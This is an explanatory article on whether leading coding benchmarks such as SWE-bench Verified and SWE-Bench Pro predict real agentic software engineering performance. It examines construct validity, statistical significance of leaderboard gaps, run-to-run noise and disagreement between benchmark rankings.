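# Does Leading a Coding Benchmark Predict Success at Agentic Software Engineering?

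## What does a coding benchmark measure, and what would its ranking have to predict?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic method of grading the answers. AI companies and independent testers run language models on it, publish the share of tasks each model solves, and rank the models on a leaderboard. The best-known benchmarks now test coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they mark the task as done. The prompts, tools and control loop around the model are called the scaffold, or in many sources the harness. The tasks in these benchmarks are repository-level, which means the agent has to change an existing codebase of many files, as programmers usually do at work.

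People use coding leaderboards to judge which model will work best for them because the tasks look like ordinary work. How far this is justified depends first on what the benchmark grades.

### One task, from issue to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later benchmarks follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or ask for features by opening an "issue". Someone then offers a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase, which the project's maintainers merge or close. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They made tasks from the 2,294 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

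One of them comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for software. In the issue, a user reports that a Sphinx extension called napoleon formats the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when a certain setting is switched on. The model receives the text of this issue and a snapshot of the Sphinx codebase from just before the real fix, but not the fix or the tests. Its answer is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

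The grading program restores the snapshot, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix in place, so they check that the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check for regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. The model gets credit for the task only if every test in both groups passes.

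On the Sphinx task, a model called SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as though the setting were always on. The attempt failed because one hidden test checks the documentation that Sphinx produces when the setting is off. The researchers had given SWE-Llama the files that needed editing, but a present-day agent has to find them itself, and the average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files.

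The leaderboard reports the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes the grading tests. This rate doesn't show which tasks a model solved. In one of the 2023 experiments, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved.

### From single functions to large changes

Earlier tests were much smaller. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that each ask for one Python function, such as one that adds one to every number in a list. HumanEval grades answers by running tests, 7.7 per problem on average, because many different programs can be correct and comparing them with a reference answer would miss most of them. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. SWE-bench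 also grades by running tests, but its tasks involve much larger programs. The average reference fix touches 32.8 lines in a codebase of 438,000 lines, and the best model in the main 2023 experiment solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In one task, the hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording never appeared in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to fix such problems. Three people screened each of 1,699 tasks, drawn from a group of 93 Python developers, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. In one example, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that the same input now gives the right expression. The screeners estimated that an experienced engineer would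 need less than fifteen minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the harder successor from the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories in several programming languages. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The hidden tests for a change this large pass only if the code has particular function names and behaviours, so people wrote a list of requirements for each issue. The Open Library list includes the name of a function the agent must write and the steps to take if Google returns two matches for one book.

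When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions built in other ways. A SWE-Bench Pro score therefore measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification much more than how well it interprets a vague one.

Scores have risen fast on both benchmarks. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June 2026 from developers' own reports lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, with Claude Fable 5 less than a point behind on each. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Which model leads also depends on the table. On Scale AI's own leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first in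 October 2026 with 61.5%, and neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 was listed. OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark because it found faulty tasks in both.

### What the score stands for

Nobody can observe "software engineering capability" directly. Measurement researchers call such a quality a construct, and they say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, October 2026) examines the construct validity of nine benchmarks taken from the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only one of the three reports included SWE-Bench Pro, so the companies were already moving away from it. All three included DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch, and Terminal-Bench, which has 66 command-line tasks.

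Berndt and colleagues could work out what eight of the nine benchmarks are supposed to measure and how. The creators of only two had stated this outright, so for the other six the researchers had to infer what was being measured from the task descriptions. Five of the eight produce only a pass rate. Two others, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, add rubrics, where a language model judges the work against a list of criteria, such as whether a change follows the conventions of the codebase.

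The researchers inferred that SWE-Bench Pro is meant to measure "software development capability", but its tasks cover only part of that. The agent produces a change from a written description, and tests verify it. A developer also has to understand requirements, design systems, review other people's code and maintain existing code, and an agent could be poor at all of these without losing a point. Users can't always make up for this by looking up the tasks most like their own, because some benchmarks don't record the details needed to find them. Of seven benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues checked for such details, four record each task's programming language and two record its difficulty.

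The study is preliminary. A single author read the papers and extracted the constructs with a language model's help, and the team did not audit how each benchmark's creators had validated it. The team states that it has not shown any benchmark to be invalid.

A test with narrow coverage may still predict performance on what it leaves out. A vocabulary test samples very little of what children learn at school, but it may rank pupils much as their teachers would if pupils with large vocabularies tend to do well at the rest. Berndt and colleagues list this property separately as predictive validity, meaning whether a measurement predicts the outcomes that theory says it should. A coding benchmark could have it too, if the model that is best at repairs checked by hidden tests is also best at work that no test covers. Finding out requires comparing the benchmark's ranking with how the models rank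 on that other work.

### Three things that "predict" can mean

Buyers, laboratories and academic researchers all use these scores. Companies cite them when addressing buyers. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, presented its new model in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and 64% cheaper. Laboratories use scores to show that a new model improves on the last one, and academic researchers use them to compare techniques.

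Safety teams use them too. In 2024 OpenAI added SWE-bench to the evaluations in its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities, to gauge how far a model could act on its own. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

These readers need different things from a score, and "the benchmark predicts real performance" can stand for at least three claims.

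- **Level:** the score gives the true success rate. A model that scores 80% also succeeds at about 80% of real tasks.
- **Order:** the ranking gives the true order. The model that scores higher also does better at work.
- **Gain:** a rise in score brings a rise in work done.

In an invented example, a company tries three models, each on 100 requests from its own developers, and counts the changes the developers keep.

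| Model | Benchmark score | Changes kept, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 42 |
| B | 70% | 40 |
| C | 60% | 25 |

The benchmark ranks the models in the correct order, but every model's score is off by at least 30 points. Equal differences in score also bring unequal gains. B scores ten points higher than C and produces 15 more usable changes, while A scores ten points higher than B and produces only two more. If A costs twice as much as B, the company could be right to trust the ranking and still get poor value by choosing A.

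Scores can also be nearly accurate while the ranking is wrong. Suppose three models score 71%, 70% and 69%, and developers keep 69%, 70% and 71% of their changes, respectively. Each score is within two percentage points of the share developers keep, but the ranking is reversed.

A buyer choosing between models at the same price needs to know only how they rank. Someone deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs to know how much better the new model is. A safety team that has set a threshold for dangerous autonomy needs to know each model's absolute level of ability, and a correct ranking would help little if the scores understated every model's ability.

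### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The usual measure for the order claim is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings agree fully, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports the scores of six models on the old version of the company's benchmark and on a harder version released in October 2026. The new version has larger tasks and stricter grading.

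| Model | Version 1.1 (place) | Version 2.0 (place) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1) | 45.5% (1) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2) | 42.8% (2) | 0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3) | 23.9% (6) | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4) | 28.6% (3) | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5) | 26.3% (4) | 1 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6) | 24.3% (5) | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. The models mostly kept their order, although their scores fell by 9 to 26 points. All of the disagreement in order comes from Cognition's own SWE-2. Without it, the other five models keep the same order and ρ is 1.

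The coefficient deserves some caution because one model can move it from 1 to 0.66. With only six models, two unrelated rankings would give a ρ of 0.66 or more by chance about one time in eleven. The coefficient also measures agreement across the whole list, while a buyer may care only about first place. If only the two leaders had swapped places, ρ would have been 0.94, but a buyer who chose the top model from the old ranking would have ended up with the second best.

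### What to check a ranking against

The easiest comparison is with another repository-level benchmark, because it needs no human judges and the same models have often been tested on both. But if both benchmarks grade with the same kind of hidden tests, they can miss the same problems in a model's code, and agreement between them is then weak evidence of how models perform on other work.

A stricter check is whether a project's maintainers would merge the agent's change after reading it, which also depends on readability, scope and fit with the rest of the code. A third approach is to build the benchmark from requests that developers actually made to a coding agent at work. Such a benchmark is called production-derived, and it includes the kind of short, underspecified instructions that SWE-Bench Pro deliberately fills out with more detail.

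The amount of work developers complete is the outcome furthest from the test and closest to what an employer pays for. It depends on more than the model, because people also spend time writing requests and checking and repairing the results. Reiter's *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* compares SWE-bench with a workplace study in which 26 engineers used the assistant GitHub Copilot on real projects and kept logs. They saved about a third of their time on the tasks where they used it, a figure Reiter suspects is too high. The savings were largest for documentation and smallest for debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). SWE-bench has almost no documentation tasks, and its tests do not measure security, speed or how easily a colleague could maintain the result. Reiter thought a model that does well on SWE-bench might also do well in such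 a study, but in January 2025 he knew of no data on this.

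## Are the differences at the top of a leaderboard real?

A ranking can predict how models will do at other work only if its order reflects more than chance. On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the two leading entries each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more come within 14 tasks of them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits this leaderboard and three related ones to find out whether gaps this small support a ranking. It analyses the task-by-task results that the SWE-bench maintainers had published for 254 submissions as of 30 July 2026, with no new model runs. Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, so even a reliable gap between two entries may be partly due to the scaffold.

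### The tasks that tell the leaders apart

If every agent in a group solves a task, or none does, that task adds the same amount to every score and can't affect the order. Liu and colleagues call the number of remaining tasks the effective size of the comparison. For a group S of agents,

n_eff(S) = the number of tasks i for which 0 < r(i) < |S|

where r(i) is the number of agents in the group that solve task i, and |S| is the number of agents in the group. On SWE-bench Verified the effective size shrinks quickly towards the top of the table.

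| Group | Tasks all of them solve | Tasks none of them solves | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public record of results for 134 systems on the same 500 tasks, lists the benchmark as not saturated. That is fair for the whole range of systems, where the effective size is 468 tasks, so the benchmark still separates strong agents from weak ones. But a buyer choosing among the top ten is relying on 164 tasks.

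The 285 tasks that all ten leaders solve tend to be easier. Before any of these agents existed, OpenAI's screeners estimated that 49% of these tasks would take less than fifteen minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 tasks that none of the ten solves. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty, more than faulty tasks, explains why the leaders' results agree so often.

The leaders could still have different strengths if each failed on different tasks. To check this, the researchers measured how far one agent's successes lie inside another's. If A is the set of tasks that the higher-scoring agent solves and B the set that the lower-scoring agent solves, then

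nesting = |A ∩ B| / |B|

which is the share of the weaker agent's successes that the stronger agent also achieves. If the successes fell on tasks at random, the expected value would be |A| / n, where n is the number of tasks. The top two entries solve 378 tasks in common, so their nesting is 378/396, or 0.955, against a baseline of 396/500, or 0.792. Among the 16 entries that solve at least 370 tasks, the median nesting is 0.935 and the baseline is 0.774.

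Some of this excess is expected, because the baseline treats all tasks as equally hard, and any two agents will overlap more than that if some tasks are easier than others. Weak agents exceed the baseline by even more. Among entries that solve 100 to 199 tasks, nesting is 0.712 against a baseline of 0.370. Because the top agents overlap so much, combining them adds little. The top two together solve 414 tasks, only 18 more than either solves alone.

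### Testing a gap between two agents

The usual way to compare two agents on the same tasks is the exact McNemar test. It uses only the discordant tasks, those that one agent solves and the other doesn't. If the agents are equally good, each discordant task is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test gives the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For b tasks that only the first agent solves and c that only the second solves, with b larger than c,

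p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses)

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

The median number of discordant tasks between neighbours in the top thirty is 61. If these split 31 to 30, p is 1, which is no evidence of a difference. A 38 to 23 split gives a p of about 0.07, which is still not significant, and a 39 to 22 split gives about 0.04. With 61 discordant tasks, one agent therefore has to lead by 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, for the difference to be significant, but the median gap between neighbours is one task.

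The lead needed for significance is smaller when two agents disagree on fewer tasks, but it is never less than six tasks. If the agents disagree on five tasks and one agent solves all five, p is 0.0625. With six such tasks, p is 0.031, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold. On a 500-task benchmark, a lead of less than 1.2 points therefore can't be significant when each agent has run once. The developers' figures from June 2026 put Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 less than a point apart on SWE-bench Verified, which is too small a gap for a single run of each to show which is better.

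Two larger gaps of the same size can differ in statistical significance, which also depends on how many tasks only one of the two models completes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on 280 chains of twenty successive requests and counted the chains that ended with every hidden test passing. Fable 5 completed 15 more chains than GLM-5.3, and GPT-6 Astra completed 15 more than GPT-5.6, a lead of 5.4 points in each case. Fable 5 completed 59 chains that GLM-5.3 did not, and GLM-5.3 completed 44 that Fable 5 did not, which left the lead well short of significance (p = 0.17). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 differed on only 51 chains, split 33 to 18, and that lead was significant (p = 0.049).

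Results for each task can give stronger evidence of a difference between models than totals do, so it matters that a leaderboard's owners publish them. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 170. A test that uses only these totals gives a p of 0.16. The McNemar test, which uses the 38 chains that only Opus 5.5 completed and the 21 that only Opus 5 completed, gives a p of 0.036.

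### Neighbours, distant pairs and tiers

Liu and colleagues applied the test to each pair of adjacent entries in the SWE-bench Verified top thirty. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Entries two to five places apart didn't differ significantly either.

The result for direct neighbours was almost inevitable. The top thirty entries all solved between 352 and 396 tasks, so the average gap between neighbours is about one and a half tasks, and any leaderboard with enough entries will have gaps that small. The finding that entries five places apart are also too close to separate is more informative.

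The test does detect differences when agents are further apart and there are more tasks. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, the 24 entries range from 0.2% to 52.6%, and 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs differ significantly. The median gap between neighbours is 42 tasks.

The Verified top thirty also contains wider gaps. Of its 435 pairs of agents, 194 differ significantly when each pair is tested on its own. Some of these could be false positives, since testing 435 pairs of equally good agents at the 5% level would produce about 22 significant results by chance. After Holm's correction, a standard adjustment that demands stronger evidence when there are many tests, 41 pairs still differ significantly, which is enough to reject the idea that all thirty agents are equally good.

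The researchers therefore suggest reporting tiers. Starting from the top, they add entries to a tier until the test distinguishes an entry from the tier's leader. That entry then leads the next tier. This method gives three tiers.

| Tier | Tasks solved | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382–396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362–378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352–359 | 10 |

With Holm's correction there are only two tiers, of 19 and 11 entries. The number of tiers depends on the rule, and two agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good. One may be a point better on a benchmark too small to show it. For the pairs at the very top, Liu and colleagues estimate that making the present gaps significant would typically take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. The table gives little reason to prefer the first entry to the eighth, so a buyer can reasonably treat all eight entries in the original first tier as candidates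 and choose among them on price or speed.

Removing the tasks that everyone solves doesn't help separate neighbours on the leaderboard. When the researchers rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that divide the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points and three neighbouring pairs swapped places. There were still no significant differences between neighbours, because the McNemar test already ignores tasks on which both systems get the same result. A leaderboard that looks harder and has wider gaps may therefore be no better evidence of the order than the old one.

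The audit's main limitation is its age. Its submissions date from 2023 to 2025, and the best one scored 79.2%, well below the 95.5% that Anthropic has since reported for Mythos 5. A model that scores 95.5% fails fewer than 25 of the 500 tasks, which leaves even less room for the leaders to differ.

### Running the same agent again

The audit had one set of results for each submission, but an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two scaffolds, at two settings each, and repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

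One of the settings was the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of each next word is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word and so produce the same output every time. In practice, rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce small differences, and the scores varied about as much as before.

A task from the web framework Django shows how a small difference between runs can change the result. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, or pieces of text. Then one continued with a plan to "search for" a class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

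Average scores don't show many such reversals. Devstral 2, a model from Mistral, solved 63.5% of the tasks on average in one scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that with five attempts at each task it would solve 76.2% at least once, but only 49.1% all five times. The outcome therefore depends on the run for about 27% of the tasks, or about 135. Two runs of the same agent would also produce discordant tasks, and this variation between runs probably explains some of the disagreement between neighbours on the leaderboard.

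Repeating the test and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but slowly. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and the same chance of detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

The three models are weaker than today's leaders, and the amount of noise varies between newer tests. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which has agents build and change web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.001 apart, while each model's grade varied by about 0.025 between three runs. Fable 5's grade varied by only 0.004. Small samples increase the noise. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.87 points for one agent on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks to 4.00 points for another on 100 SWE-Bench Pro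 tasks.

Repeating a benchmark doesn't remove score differences caused by the test conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when agents had different amounts of computing resources. The most and least generous set-ups gave scores 6 points apart, a larger gap than the one between many leading models. If two companies test their own models on different machines, part of the difference in scores may come from the machines.

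### Current models on harder tasks

The public leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro shows a margin of error beside each score, and Deng and colleagues let models share a place if their margins overlap. Under this rule, Muse Spark 1.1 (61.5%, ±3.1 points), GPT-5.4 (59.1%, about ±3.6) and the older Muse Spark (55.0%, about ±3.6) share first place.

The rule is too lenient for the older Muse Spark, because overlapping margins are a common but poor test of whether two scores differ. Muse Spark trails the leader by 6.5 points, which is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, even without accounting for the fact that both models attempted the same 731 tasks. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if the two models were equally good. GPT-5.4 trails by 2.4 points, only about one standard error, so these figures don't establish which of the top two is better.

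Neither margin accounts for faulty tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, or around 220 of 731, while the leader solved only about 18 more tasks than GPT-5.4. Even a statistically significant lead could therefore come partly from a model's luck or skill in passing tests that reject correct solutions.

New benchmarks can separate current models more clearly. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, had engineers write 100 new tasks for existing codebases and ran seven models five times on each. Their graders give partial credit, so a model that completes most of a change scores above one that completes little. On DeepSWE, four of the seven had been within 0.9 points of each other, which is about one task out of 113. On the new benchmark the seven models spread over 35 points and fell into four tiers:

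- Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%)
- Claude Fable 5.1 (46.5%)
- Gemini 3.8 Flash (40.0%)
- Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 (32.2% to 33.5%)

The order between tiers is well supported. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on 82 of the 100 tasks. First place is uncertain, because Opus 5.5 did better than Astra on 53 tasks and worse on 41, and the 95% interval for its lead runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. Some of the spread comes from the study's design. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks because they were hard for current models, and they replaced runs that hit a step or output limit instead of counting them as failures. They replaced 27 runs of Opus 5.5 and none of Astra's, which may have helped Opus 5.5.

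The same experiment shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. The margins were 3.3 to 5.5 points for drawing a different set of 100 tasks and 0.4 to 1.9 points for repeating the runs on the same tasks. The margins for repeated runs are small partly because they describe an average of five runs. For a single run, they would be a little more than twice as large, or up to about 4 points.

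Other results from 2026 also show a mixture of clear and unclear gaps. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, three of the nine neighbouring pairs, including first and second place, differ significantly before correction for multiple tests. But GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash each completed 143 chains, including 41 that the other failed. On the 110 tasks of *GameEngineBench* (2026), which involve work on a networked game engine, Fable 5 solved every task that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved and 40 more. Gemini led DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it solved only 8 tasks that DeepSeek failed and failed 5 that DeepSeek solved, which is no evidence of a difference.

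Two models with statistically tied averages can still suit different users. On the tasks by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, and Astra did so on 36. Astra earned full credit in all five attempts on 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 did so on nine. Someone who can run an agent several times and check the results would get more from Opus 5.5, while someone who needs to rely on the first attempt has a reason to choose Astra.

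## Do models rank the same way on different coding benchmarks?

A model with a statistically sound lead on one benchmark may not lead on another. If it leads SWE-bench Verified because it is good at repairing Python libraries, the ranking may differ on tasks that use other languages or require larger changes. Comparing rankings from several benchmarks can show whether this happens, and it takes little work because most of the scores already exist.

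### Agreement across a wide range of models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The last two figures are reversed in Epoch AI's notes on its method, apparently by mistake.) A model that ranks high on one coding benchmark therefore tends to rank high on others, and usually on mathematics too.

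Epoch AI cautions that some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, which aren't a random sample, and that the correlations depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the right order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and rankings of models released so close together may well differ between benchmarks.

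The agreement extends to the whole set of scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first sum accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, including 0.29 for Aider polyglot (a set of short programming exercises), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.22 for GSO, which tests whether agents can make code faster. Epoch AI interprets this sum as general capability.

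Half the variance remains unexplained, so a model can do considerably better on one benchmark than its general level suggests. The share is also uncertain, because many models lack scores on many benchmarks and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. Those estimates could make the scores look more uniform than they are.

The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data. Its largest positive weights were on benchmarks where agents do office work or operate a computer, and its negative weights were on vision tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". None of its seven largest weights is on a code-repair benchmark, so it doesn't by itself show that Claude models are better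 programmers than you would expect from their general level.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's place on a general index with its place on indices built only from software engineering or mathematics benchmarks. Most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their general index implied, and worse on mathematics, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Choosing a coding model by its general index would therefore tend to undervalue Claude.

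The general component could exist because a single underlying ability improves performance on every task, or because developers work on many separate skills at once since customers want all of them. Both would make benchmark scores rise together, but in the second case a high rank on the skills developers worked on would be weaker evidence of ability in the ones they neglected. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

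### Why close rivals agree less

Buyers usually choose among a few recent models with similar scores. Within such a group, the correlation between two benchmarks is lower than it is across models released years apart, even if the relationship between the benchmarks is the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at r across all models, and rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first then has slope r. It explains r² of the variance in the second score and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Now keep only a group of models whose scores on the first benchmark have a standard deviation of k, a fraction of the original spread. The line explains r²k² of the variance within this group, but the unexplained part is still 1 − r². The correlation within the group is therefore

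r' = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.9 and k = 0.3, this is 0.27 / √(0.19 + 0.0729), or about 0.53.

| Spread of the group, as a fraction of the full spread (k) | r' if r = 0.9 | r' if r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A k of about 0.3 is realistic for the top of a leaderboard. On Scale AI's public SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, the standard deviation is about 17 points across all 25 scores and about 6 points across the top five, which gives a k of 0.35.

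The formula assumes that the two scores have a straight-line relationship, that the scatter around the line is the same for weak and strong models, and that the group was selected by its scores on the first benchmark. Nearly solved benchmarks break the first two assumptions because scores bunch up just below 100%. The formula is for Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, so it is only a rough guide to what happens to a rank correlation such as Epoch AI's 0.79.

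Recent results show that model rankings can differ widely between coding benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, lists results for six strong models on several of these benchmarks. Each model's rank is in brackets.

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% (1) | 57.9% (1) | 53.3% (3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% (2) | 19.1% (6) | 43.6% (6) |
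| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% (3) | 52.6% (3) | 53.4% (2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% (4) | 37.3% (5) | 47.5% (5) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% (5) | 44.5% (4) | 53.5% (1) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% (6) | 55.8% (2) | 50.9% (4) |

The rank correlation between DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench is 0.03, and between DeepSWE and FrontierCode it is −0.20. Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode agree more, at 0.49. Much of the disagreement comes from the narrow range of scores. The six models span less than 7 points on DeepSWE, or about eight of its 113 tasks, so their order there is weak evidence of which is better. On FrontierCode, the top three are within 0.2 points of each other, and OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code that a maintainer could merge.

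Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, trails Astra by 0.3 points on DeepSWE and by 38.8 points on Terminal-Bench, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. Someone who used only DeepSWE would have considered the two models equal and missed Astra's large lead in command-line work.

In other comparisons with Terminal-Bench, too, a few models change rank a lot while the rest roughly keep their places. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) found that two models accounted for most of the disagreement between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kimi K2 fell from fourth on SWE-bench Verified to eighth on Terminal-Bench, and Gemma 4 26B rose from ninth to sixth. In the scores R&D World compiled, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on SWE-Bench Pro but trailed it by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

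### Two benchmarks of the same skill

Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE test different kinds of work, so some disagreement between their rankings is unsurprising. GSO and SWE-fficiency are much more alike. Both test whether an agent can make existing code run faster without breaking it, and both compare the result with an expert's optimisation. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of eight models that appear on both leaderboards, all using the OpenHands scaffold.

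Across eight models, the rank correlation between GSO and SWE-fficiency was only 0.452. Two unrelated rankings of eight models would reach a correlation of 0.452 or more about one time in eight. The two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models differently. GPT-5, for example, came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. GSO counts a task as a success if the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as the expert's, and the score is the share of successes. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the expert's to get a ratio SR, then takes a harmonic mean over all N tasks:

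score = N / Σ (1 / max(SRᵢ, 0.001))

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent matches the expert, and can add 1,000 if the agent fails completely. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and failed completely on the other would score 0.33 instead of 1. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with a score of 0.225, even though a single task made up a third of its sum. Without that task, it would have scored about 0.34. Across all eight models, each model's ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of its sum.

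When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results with GSO's rule, the correlation with GSO rose from 0.452 to 0.762. They also tried keeping the harmonic mean but raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so no task could add more than 2 to the sum.

| Model | Place on GSO | Place on SWE-fficiency | Place on SWE-fficiency with the higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
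| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

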